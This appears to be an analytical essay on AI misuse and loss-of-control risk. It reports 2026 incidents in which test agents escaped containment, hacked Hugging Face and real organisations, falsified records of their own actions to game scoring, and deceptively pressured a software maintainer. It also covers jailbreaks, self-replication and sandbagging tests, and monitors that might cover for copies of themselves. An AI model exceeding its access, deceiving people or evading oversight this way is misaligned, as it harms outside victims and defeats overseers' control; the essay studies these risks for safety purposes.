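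The estimates behind the medians also varied widely. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of participants put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. "Human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, so not all of the risk comes from attackers.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, considers only lone attackers and combines past cases, expert opinion and base rates in a simple model. The model assumes that AI enables another 10% of people with science degrees to produce a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, and no deaths from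 such epidemics in nearly all years.

### Why quiet years settle so little

Suppose the true yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic is constant and is either 0.3% or 1.5%, the two medians from the first survey. The chance of five years without one is 0.997⁵, or 98.5%, at the lower risk and 0.985⁵, or 92.7%, at the higher risk. The ratio of these chances is about 1.06, so five years without an epidemic are only slight evidence for the lower figure.

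| Years without an epidemic | Chance if the risk is 0.3% | Chance if the risk is 1.5% | Factor in favour of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.5% | 92.7% | 1.06 |
| 20 | 94.2% | 73.9% | 1.27 |
| 50 | 86.1% | 47.0% | 1.83 |

It would take about 190 years without such an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower figure by ten to one. Yet the difference between the two figures amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, since each epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people.

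A single epidemic within the five years would be much stronger evidence, favouring the higher figure by a factor of nearly five, if people could agree on whether humans had caused it. We would therefore learn almost nothing by waiting for evidence unless a disaster happened.

Sceptics can fairly cite years without an epidemic as evidence against predictions of imminent catastrophe. If the yearly risk were 30%, there would be only a 17% chance of going five years without an epidemic, so after five such years most people should stop believing that estimate. But the same record can't distinguish a low risk from one five times as high.

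Unlike catastrophic attacks, bombings happen often enough for researchers to measure changes in their rate. Suppose a country normally has 20 bombings a year, and AI might have doubled the rate to 40. If the next year again brings 20, that result is more than 400 times as likely under the old rate as under the doubled one, provided the bombings are independent of each other. One year of police records would therefore be nearly enough to settle whether the rate had doubled. If it had, researchers would still have to work out whether AI was responsible.

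The best statistics are on bombings, which are the harm that could grow the least and a poor guide to epidemics. Steady bombing figures would be good evidence that chatbots haven't made bombers much more effective, but almost no evidence about whether a much better model could help someone start an epidemic.

Counting failed attempts could provide faster evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 serious attempts to make a biological weapon for every one that causes an epidemic. The two risk figures, 0.3% and 1.5% a year, would then imply a 6% or 30% chance of an attempt each year, assuming at most one attempt a year. Five years without an attempt would be more than four times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one, whereas five years without an epidemic would be only 1.06 times as likely. This method works only if police and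 intelligence services notice most attempts and publish what they find, and they often have reasons not to publish.

Repeating the laboratory trial with new models would be easier. In Parry and colleagues' survey, respondents' median estimate of the risk would roughly double, to 0.7%, if a later trial found novices five times as likely to succeed with AI. It would be 1.3% if half of the trial's participants succeeded. Forecasters do seem willing to revise their estimates of catastrophic risk in response to a harmless experiment.

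### Would AGI break the trend?

Some people object that these trends can't be used to predict the risks from AGI, because AGI would be a different kind of thing. A chatbot gives advice to a person, who needs a motive, materials and some skill to use it. An AGI might make its own plans, pay people to do the physical work and correct its mistakes without help. On this view, counting how often chatbots help unskilled bombers is of little use in forecasting the harm AGI could do.

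Amodei made a similar distinction in 2023. He listed large-scale misuse among the risks of the next two to three years, and placed concerns about control in a later period, when AI would act with much more autonomy. He noted that most AI systems at the time were passive and only talked to their users.

In software, AI has since moved well past that line without any obvious break. In about three years, AISI went from questioning chatbots to watching models take over a protected network. The later systems were still general-purpose language models from the same companies, with tools and more training. Someone following the hacking results closely would have had good reason to expect agents that could attack a network on their own, even if AGI remained some way off.

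The objection still has some merit, because the trend gave little warning of how the newest models would work. On the Zero Energy network, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier networks. The speed of progress surprised AISI, according to The Jakarta Post, even though few organisations follow AI progress more closely. AISI had cautioned in the spring that its trend couldn't show when AI would reach any particular level of ability.

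The objection is stronger for bombs and biology, where an attacker still has to do physical work that a chatbot can't do. An AGI that could direct hired workers or run an automated laboratory might suddenly remove that obstacle, and today's modest results with novices would then be a bad guide. Those results are therefore less reassuring, but they aren't evidence of a coming catastrophe. To find out whether the obstacle is shrinking, researchers would have to test AI with the equipment and hired help an attacker might use, instead of giving a beginner a chatbot.

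## Would the same skills matter if an AI acted on its own?

A criminal who uses an AI model to break into a company already has a motive and gets some of the skill from the model. The shared-capability reading is that an AI acting against its developers' wishes would need much the same skill, so today's malware shows some of what such an AI could do. The malware doesn't show whether an AI would ever act that way.

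### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Capability is what a system can do. Propensity is what it tends to do when nobody has asked for it. Opportunity is the access it has, such as an internet connection or a set of passwords. A locksmith is able to open your front door, but almost certainly wouldn't rob you, and couldn't do it from another city. An AI agent can cause harm on its own only if all three are present:

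**chance of harm per run = chance the agent has access × chance it tries, given access × chance it succeeds, given that it tries**

A misuse test measures only whether a model can carry out an attack, because the tester supplies the request and the target. AISI's test on the Zero Energy network showed that GPT-6 Astra could break into a protected network when told to, but it didn't measure how often the model would break into one while doing some other job.

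Refusal tests also measure how a model responds to a person who wants help, not whether it would attack on its own. A model that refuses every would-be hacker could still break into a computer because that was the quickest way to finish an innocent task, while one might help anyone who asked and never start an attack by itself.

### Which skills carry over

| Skill | Use to a human attacker | Use to an AI outside human direction |
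|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws and writing exploits | Getting into a victim's systems | Getting out of the environment its developer runs it in |
| Collecting passwords and moving between machines | Reaching valuable data | Gaining computing power, copying itself |
| Avoiding detection | Evading antivirus software and investigators | Evading its developer's monitoring |
| Planning over many steps | Running an attack with little supervision | Continuing without any person's help |
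| Deceiving people | Phishing | Getting people to do what software can't |
| Knowing how explosives work | Building a bomb | Very little, unless someone builds it |

Researchers already test for some of the skills in the right-hand column. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) treats self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers, as one of the abilities an AI would need to evade human control. Success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models could also sometimes deliberately do badly on a test when prompted to. At the time, AISI had no evidence that models had attempted either without prompting.

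An AI that copied itself would have to obtain a server, log in and install software, which is routine work for system administrators as well as criminals. The skills that an uncontrolled AI would share with malware authors are therefore mostly general computing skills. Researchers could learn a lot about them from tests of ordinary programming, without counting crimes.

Knowledge of explosives would be of little use to an AI acting on its own, because software can't build a bomb. If an AI could hire people to build one, or trick them into it, its unusual ability would be managing people, which tests of bomb-making knowledge don't measure. Advice on avoiding the police might be slightly more useful, though hiding a purchase from a shopkeeper has little in common with hiding network traffic from a security team.

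### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents used most of the hacking skills in the table without a human attacker. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of challenges in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden "flag". The company ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, according to the company's *The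 Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

This is strong evidence of capability because the agents exploited previously unknown flaws and divided up the work. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached some goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, so testing one agent at a time would have understated the danger.

The agents also used their hacking skill to break through the controls and get internet access, which OpenAI hadn't given them. In the formula, hacking skill can therefore raise both the chance that an agent has access and the chance that it succeeds. This is probably the best reason to think that malware matters for loss of control, and knowledge of explosives has no similar effect.

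The evidence on propensity is harder to interpret. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but many had tasks they couldn't complete as instructed. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 challenges (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but expected the scoring program to check how they had got them, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The program made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

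The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. At the attack's height, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board joined in anyway. A few declined, and one vetoed a plan to email a stranger because it considered that manipulative. The investigators found none that tried to alert a human. About 7% of the agents they studied had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, apparently in small tests of ways to fool the scoring program. Agents could use the same skill to mislead people.

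A model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why it acts. Wijk and colleagues checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents recognised the attack as unintended. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

The break-in was only partly a loss of control, because the agents acted outside human direction but people could still stop them. Hugging Face locked them out of its systems on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the runs after a security alert on 19 July. OpenAI's main problem was that it didn't notice what the agents were doing. The activity on the rebuilt message board had begun 11 days before the alert, and an OpenAI team had seen similar behaviour in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports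 that the company missed several such signs.

### Two more sets of tests that reached real targets

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The models were instructed to attack fictional targets and told that they had no internet access. They did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

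These incidents are weak evidence of new capability, since the models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The three models differed in what they did when signs emerged that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and didn't stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing malicious software would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The software ran on 15 real systems.
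- An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That seems fair where the model mistook a real system for part of the exercise. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, although in two of its four runs the model concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

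Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But this rate is a poor measure of the model's tendency to attack real systems, because many of those runs may never have given it the chance. A better measure would be how often the model attacked a real system when it could have done so and had reason to know the system was real.

The third case comes from the UK's AISI, whose *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models in July. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI shut down the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting real-world harm.

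The incident is most informative about propensity, because nobody had suggested deceiving anyone. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, it was the clearest example AISI had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. Mistakes in some prompts made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had created the opportunity by giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' hacking filters, and it hadn't told them what they must not do online. The attempts failed, so they aren't strong evidence of capability.

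AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. These rates may overstate how much the models differ in their inclination to take such actions. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. The other five models may also have been less able to carry out such actions.

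### Were these just badly contained tests?

One could reply that all these agents were pursuing goals people had given them. They were being tested with weakened safeguards, on tasks that rewarded breaking into computers and were sometimes impossible. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt, which seems unlikely because the companies were admitting to unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and AISI, which sells no models, was reporting its own mistakes.

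OpenAI found that using the instructions and supporting software from the public version of ChatGPT could cut the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI made this measurement itself, on the type of test where the problem first appeared. Even a reduction that large leaves some risk when a company runs many agents. For example, if one run in 100,000 went wrong with the extra protections, down from one in 1,000 without them, 10 million runs a day would still produce about 100 failures.

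The incidents also don't show an AI with aims unrelated to its task, and Anthropic says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. But people can lose control of an AI that is pursuing a goal they gave it, as happens in the paperclip thought experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stop using a misbehaving AI long before it has much power. OpenAI's quarantine of the model mainly responsible for the attack supports them. But they assume that somebody notices the misbehaviour, and OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing.

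The sceptics' argument about motive is stronger. Unlike loss of control, misuse requires a person who wants to do harm. A rise in AI-assisted crime could therefore mean only that more criminals had started using AI, while the models still followed instructions. The Hugging Face attack could have happened without any criminals. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

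Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence. The seriousness of the warning depends partly on what the agents would have refused to do. One of them wouldn't email a stranger, yet hundreds were willing to break into a company's servers. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The August investigation did not cover that question.

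### Do more capable models misbehave more?

Someone trying to learn about propensity from hacking scores would need the two to rise or fall together. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, designed an experiment to measure propensity separately from skill:

1. A model gets a job and two simulated tools that could finish it. One is permitted. The other is forbidden and comes with an explicit warning about the harm it would do.
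2. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the model learns that the fault isn't its own.
3. Messages put the model under growing pressure, for example from a deadline or a shortage of money.
4. The test ends when the model uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out.

Using the forbidden tool takes no special skill, so whether a model uses it shows what the model would be inclined to do if it had a dangerous ability. The 979 scenarios cover hacking, self-proliferation, biology and chemistry, and each comes with six kinds of pressure.

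Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on the measure of how readily models chose the forbidden tool under pressure, the highest of the four models that Sehwag and colleagues highlight, and OpenAI's o3 scored the lowest. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name, even though its function and the warning stayed the same. Similarly, chatbots in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark complied more often when the same technical request came with a research purpose. In both cases, safety training seems to have taught models to react more to suspicious wording than to consequences. A misuse test can therefore provide a small clue about propensity by showing how easily a change of wording gets around a model's safety training.

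Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is "largely decoupled" from propensity. A more capable model therefore won't necessarily behave worse, and its hacking score is a poor guide to how it will behave. The incidents of 2026 broadly fit this. OpenAI's research model and Mythos 5 were both highly capable and went far outside their tasks, while of the three models, only Anthropic's newest stopped.

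Training may explain more of the difference. OpenAI examined a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. It found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during the run, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. In principle, a developer could change what it rewards and get an equally skilled model that behaves better.

PropensityBench is artificial because the permitted tool never works, so the model has to choose between failing and misbehaving. An employee in that position could ask a manager for help. But OpenAI's agents were in much the same position when they were given impossible ExploitGym tasks, so this forced choice now looks fairly realistic. The models in the experiment date from 2025, so we can infer little about current models from their exact scores.

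More capable models can be more dangerous even if they are no more likely to attempt something harmful. Suppose a model with the necessary access has a 1% chance of trying to copy itself to another computer. If its chance of success when it tries rises from 5% to 60%, as success rates did in AISI's self-replication tests, the overall chance that it copies itself rises from 0.05% to 0.6%. To cancel that twelvefold increase, developers would have to reduce the chance that it tries from 1% to about 0.08%.

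### How much of the link survives

Many of the skills used in malware attacks would also matter if an AI acted on its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used exposed passwords, unknown flaws and access to cloud systems, much as human hackers do. Better hacking tools would therefore make an AI more dangerous if it were inclined to exceed its instructions, and might help it escape the restrictions meant to contain it. Evidence that models have this inclination comes from watching what agents do when they are given a task and nobody has asked them to break the rules, not from criminals' success with AI.

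Bomb-making knowledge would be of little use to an AI acting on its own today. Knowledge of explosives would have made no difference in any of the 2026 incidents. The chemistry scenarios in PropensityBench don't depend on what a model knows either, because the simulated tool supplies the dangerous ability. A chatbot's answers about bombs may show how superficial its safety training is, but its answers on many other subjects could do the same. Knowing how to make bombs would matter more if AI systems gained direct control of laboratories or factories, where they could use that knowledge without persuading anyone to help.

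## Does work on misuse now prepare for later risks, and what does it cost?

The view that work against misuse also builds what people will need against later risks seems true of only some tools. Developers use both filters and monitoring against misuse. A filter that checks users' messages for dangerous requests couldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because nobody asked them to do it. Closer monitoring might have stopped them, because they were active for days before OpenAI reacted.

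### Which tools would still help

| Tool | Against catastrophic misuse | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Puts off casual attackers, but skilled ones get round it | Little help, since an agent can misbehave without a harmful request |
| Filters | Useful on models the developer runs, useless on downloaded ones | Little help, unless developers build new ones that check an agent's actions |
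| Monitoring | Can catch people who keep trying | Very useful if developers also watch their own agents |
| Outside testing | Shows which models need protection | Useful if testers record what agents do unasked |
| Incident reporting | Warns others about a method of attack | Useful, and has already worked once |
| Capability thresholds | Have pushed developers to build filters | Uncertain, because the relevant behaviour is hard to measure |

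Monitoring probably carries over best to later risks. Companies already watch for employees who steal secrets, and they can watch AI agents in much the same way. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks. Under the policy, it plans to keep central records of its critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". However, the AI doing the searching might miss or hide misbehaviour by a copy of itself. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had the same worry about using GPT-5.6 Sol.

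Watching only customers would miss much of the danger. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that rules about releasing models overlook companies' internal use of them, which may produce some of the most serious future risks. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from agents that OpenAI was running in its own tests.

Incident reporting has the best record so far. Anthropic might never have looked for the break-ins by its own models without OpenAI's disclosure. A reporting system set up for criminal misuse could also handle such cases, as long as companies had to report their agents' actions as well as their customers'.

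Outside testing can also serve both purposes, and AISI already tests models for hacking and self-replication. But hacking tests are dangerous. In 2026, agents in tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all acted against real targets, so testers will need much better containment as models improve.

Capability thresholds have a mixed record. Anthropic reports that it developed better filters because of its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. California, New York and the EU have since adopted rules that require developers to publish such frameworks.

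Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly didn't happen. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Thresholds for loss of control will probably be even harder to apply, because it is easier to test how well a model answers biology questions than to find out what it will do when nobody is directing it.

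### How long safeguards hold

AISI's December 2025 report has the best public evidence that safeguards can improve. Its experts attacked two leading models released six months apart, looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different harmful requests. They found one for the older model in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and a new method for the newer model. The jailbreaks worked on 98% of requests about biological misuse on the older model and 89% on the newer one.

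The better safeguards therefore made the attack slower but not much less successful. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time would cost $1,400, which a state or a ransomware gang could easily afford. AISI expects a novice to need far longer, so the safeguards may stop many lone attackers. By the time of the report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

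The improvement was also very uneven. On one model, the experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. AISI points out that a subject with few innocent uses is easier to block. By that reasoning, bomb-making requests should be easier to block than malware requests.

More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. When AISI compared models' scores on a standard capability test with their resistance to attack, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The developer's effort seemed to matter much more. An AGI could therefore have weak safeguards if its developer was in a hurry or short of money.

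### What the open-weight delay gives defenders

Even excellent safeguards on closed models can't prevent misuse of a comparable model that anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months. GLM-5.2, the best open model AISI tested, did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

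AISI describes the delay as time for defenders to prepare. The table shows how long an organisation would be exposed if it started preparing on the day a closed model came out and finished after an open model caught up.

| Time needed to build the defence | Months exposed if the delay is 4 months | Months exposed if the delay is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 2 | 0 |
| 12 months | 8 | 5 |
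| 24 months | 20 | 17 |

A delay of this length gives a software company time to fix a flaw and a careful customer time to install the fix, but it is far too short for a hospital that has to find the money to replace its old computers. Because new models keep arriving, an organisation that always needs 12 months to respond would stay 5 to 8 months behind the open models. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continues, that length would roughly double or triple in 5 to 8 months.

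Defenders could get more time if they learned about an ability before the model's release. If a developer shared its test results two months early, a delay of four months would become six. But some attackers don't have to wait for an open model, because they can jailbreak a closed one or use it with stolen API keys.

The length of the delay is uncertain. AISI made little effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably slightly underestimated them. It also cautions that its result doesn't predict how soon an open model will match the large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. Later in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed well below the newest frontier models. But April's models were only about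 three months old by then, so this result is consistent with a delay of 4 to 7 months and doesn't show that the gap has grown.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 and that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block requests to write exploits or carry out attacks. Open models are also often cheaper. AISI estimates that a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2. Attackers who wait may therefore get a similar ability at a lower price and with fewer safeguards.

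### Restrict access, or strengthen defences?

Governments could try to lengthen the delay by restricting who can have dangerous models. They could require a licence to release a model, make developers guard its weights against theft, or track the advanced chips used for training. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a milder policy in which developers release a model's weights only after showing that the risks are manageable. Its best argument is that nobody can undo a release.

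This kind of policy works only if every capable developer follows it. The Centre for Future Generations notes that in 2025 Anthropic had flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while anyone could download DeepSeek's R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common test existed to check this. An American or European law also couldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights in China.

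Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, raises a more basic objection in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any particular ability falls quickly. If a model that can help a novice attack a power grid cost $100 million to train, and that cost fell by two-thirds every year, it would be about $3.7 million after three years and about $400,000 after five. A regulator who began by watching a few large companies would later have to watch universities and small firms, and eventually individuals. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until anyone with enough land was a suspect.

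In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan add that a policy of restriction depends on a single barrier. If a technical breakthrough made training much cheaper, the barrier would fail and leave a society that relied on it unprepared. They would rather spend money on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their proposals include using AI to test the security of schools, hospitals and power grids, paying experts to report software flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They don't oppose every restriction. They regard limits on chip exports as modest, and think testing models before release could be useful if it gave defenders more time.

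Kapoor and Narayanan raise the best objection to relying on resilience. Resilience requires legislators to find money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organisations to change how they work, and they admit that the US government isn't known for doing such things well. If open models catch up in 4 to 7 months, a sensible programme that takes five years will leave people exposed for most of those five years. It may also be impossible to make a country resilient enough to a disease that spreads quickly and kills many of those it infects.

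In practice, restriction and adaptation depend on each other. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restriction, and Toner wants short delays to give defenders time to prepare. She calls the period between the first model gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". Six months of restricted access achieves very little unless defenders use the time to fix weaknesses, which is much easier with that much notice. The main disagreement is over how long restrictions should last and how much power governments should have to enforce them.

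Toner doesn't extend her argument to loss of control. She is much less confident that gradual adaptation would work for that risk, because people have long experience of criminals getting better tools but no experience of machines more capable than themselves. Restriction is also a more practical response to loss of control if the danger comes from the most advanced models, because training one takes an enormous number of chips and few organisations can do it.

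She suspects that some people who campaign for restrictions are at least as worried about AI takeover as about misuse, but talk about hackers and bioterrorists as "a fig leaf for their real concerns" because misuse sounds more respectable. This criticism matters for anyone who cites bomb-making chatbots to argue for rules on AGI. A law against dangerous chatbot answers would have to cover a huge number of cheap models, and it could be intrusive while doing almost nothing about loss of control. A law about AGI might need to cover only a few very expensive models.

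### The costs of a false alarm

Safeguards burden legitimate users even if AI adds little to misuse. Suppose 1 in every 100,000 questions about computer security comes from an attacker, and a filter blocks 90% of attackers' questions and 1% of everyone else's. Out of 10 million questions, it would block 90 from attackers and about 100,000 from other people. These figures are invented, but any filter for a rare kind of misuse has this problem. Some of the people refused would be defenders, like the Hugging Face staff who couldn't get help from closed models during the break-in.

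Restrictions can also concentrate control. Under a licensing system, officials would decide which companies may release a model, and the largest companies could best afford the lawyers. Lawfare warns that an arbitrary process with unclear standards may reward good relations with the government as much as safety. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that the government's powers would keep growing, because AI won't be the last technology with dangerous uses. They ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop, for example whether they would limit the movement of AI researchers between countries.

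Lawmakers may also restrict the wrong thing. The US government once treated encryption software as a danger because criminals could use it to hide their messages. It limited exports, proposed guaranteeing officials a way to read private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the government had succeeded, it would have weakened a defence that nearly everyone now uses.

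The encryption case shows that governments can reverse a mistaken rule, but not that they usually do. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention that terrorist attacks with dynamite helped expand the FBI's surveillance, which people came to accept.

### The costs of waiting

Waiting for clear evidence avoids these drawbacks but risks an irreversible mistake. The Centre for Future Generations argues that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far isn't evidence that open models are safe. This is right for very rare attacks, because a few years without one provide almost no evidence about the risk.

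Preparing to act has fewer downsides than acting. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this "building the brakes," which means giving people the option to slow AI development if stronger evidence shows that they need to. Slowing down might require ways of checking what companies and other countries are doing, and nobody could set those up in a week. One objection is that a government with this power may use it too readily, or against companies it dislikes.

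Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if the danger from AI is real. It is worth buying if the chance of that danger being real is above 10%. Now suppose the precaution is better computer security for hospitals, which would also prevent $8 billion of damage by ordinary criminals whether or not the danger from AI is real. That leaves a net cost of $2 billion, so the precaution is worth buying if the chance is above 2%.

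A licensing system has fewer benefits if the danger isn't real, so its supporters need stronger evidence than supporters of defences that are useful anyway. This is a good reason to begin with those defences. But it assumes that they would prevent the same damage as licensing, and nobody knows whether that is true for loss of control. Someone who thinks better hospital computers would be useless against a hostile superintelligence has no reason to prefer them to licensing just because they are cheap.

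### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Critics of talk about AI catastrophe often argue that it distracts from harm already happening. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* criticises, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. This argument assumes that attention is limited, so that more concern about one risk means less about another.

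Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophic risks makes the public less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines and short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

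In the first experiment, headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Their rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points. In the third and largest experiment, every group considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons they made. When they repeated the test with more people in the third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. Their evidence counts against a large distraction effect, at least right after people read a few headlines.

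The survey experiments are much weaker evidence about money and staff. Someone filling in a survey can rate two risks highly, but a safety team that spends a month on bomb filters can't spend the same month studying agents. The immediate harms in the experiments were also mainly things like bias, misinformation and job losses, so the results may not apply to bombs and malware. Researchers would need to track budgets, staff and laws over several years to find out whether one concern crowds out the other.

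Work on misuse and work on loss of control may compete to some extent for effort inside companies. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, has emphasised how much work the company's current security protections took. Those protections keep thieves from stealing a model and might also make it harder for a model to copy itself out of the company, so the effort could help against both risks. A filter that recognises questions about explosives also takes effort, but it is of almost no use against loss of control.

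### Anthropic's pledge and the Senate's plans

Anthropic's original policy implied that the company would pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, but version 3.0 removed that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it didn't make sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". The removal weakens the case that work on misuse prepares for later risks, because the pledge was one of the few parts of the policy that could have applied to any catastrophic risk, including loss of control.

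The old pledge was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, that a footnote already let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors didn't have similar ones. They had doubted that the company would ever pause. They think it is better for a company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it won't honor, but they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, though any company can do that.

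Anthropic kept its existing protections and now promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It still writes these reports itself and must get an outside review only in limited circumstances. Without the pledge, Anthropic could conclude in a report that a model's risk is unacceptable and release the model anyway. Such a report would at least give governments a reason to act.

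The new policy also no longer mentions hacking, and it adds a category for "high-stakes sabotage", in which a model with extensive access interferes with how later models are trained or used. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have decided that hacking was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability Critical that September, so two leading developers seem to disagree about whether malware belongs on a list of catastrophic risks.

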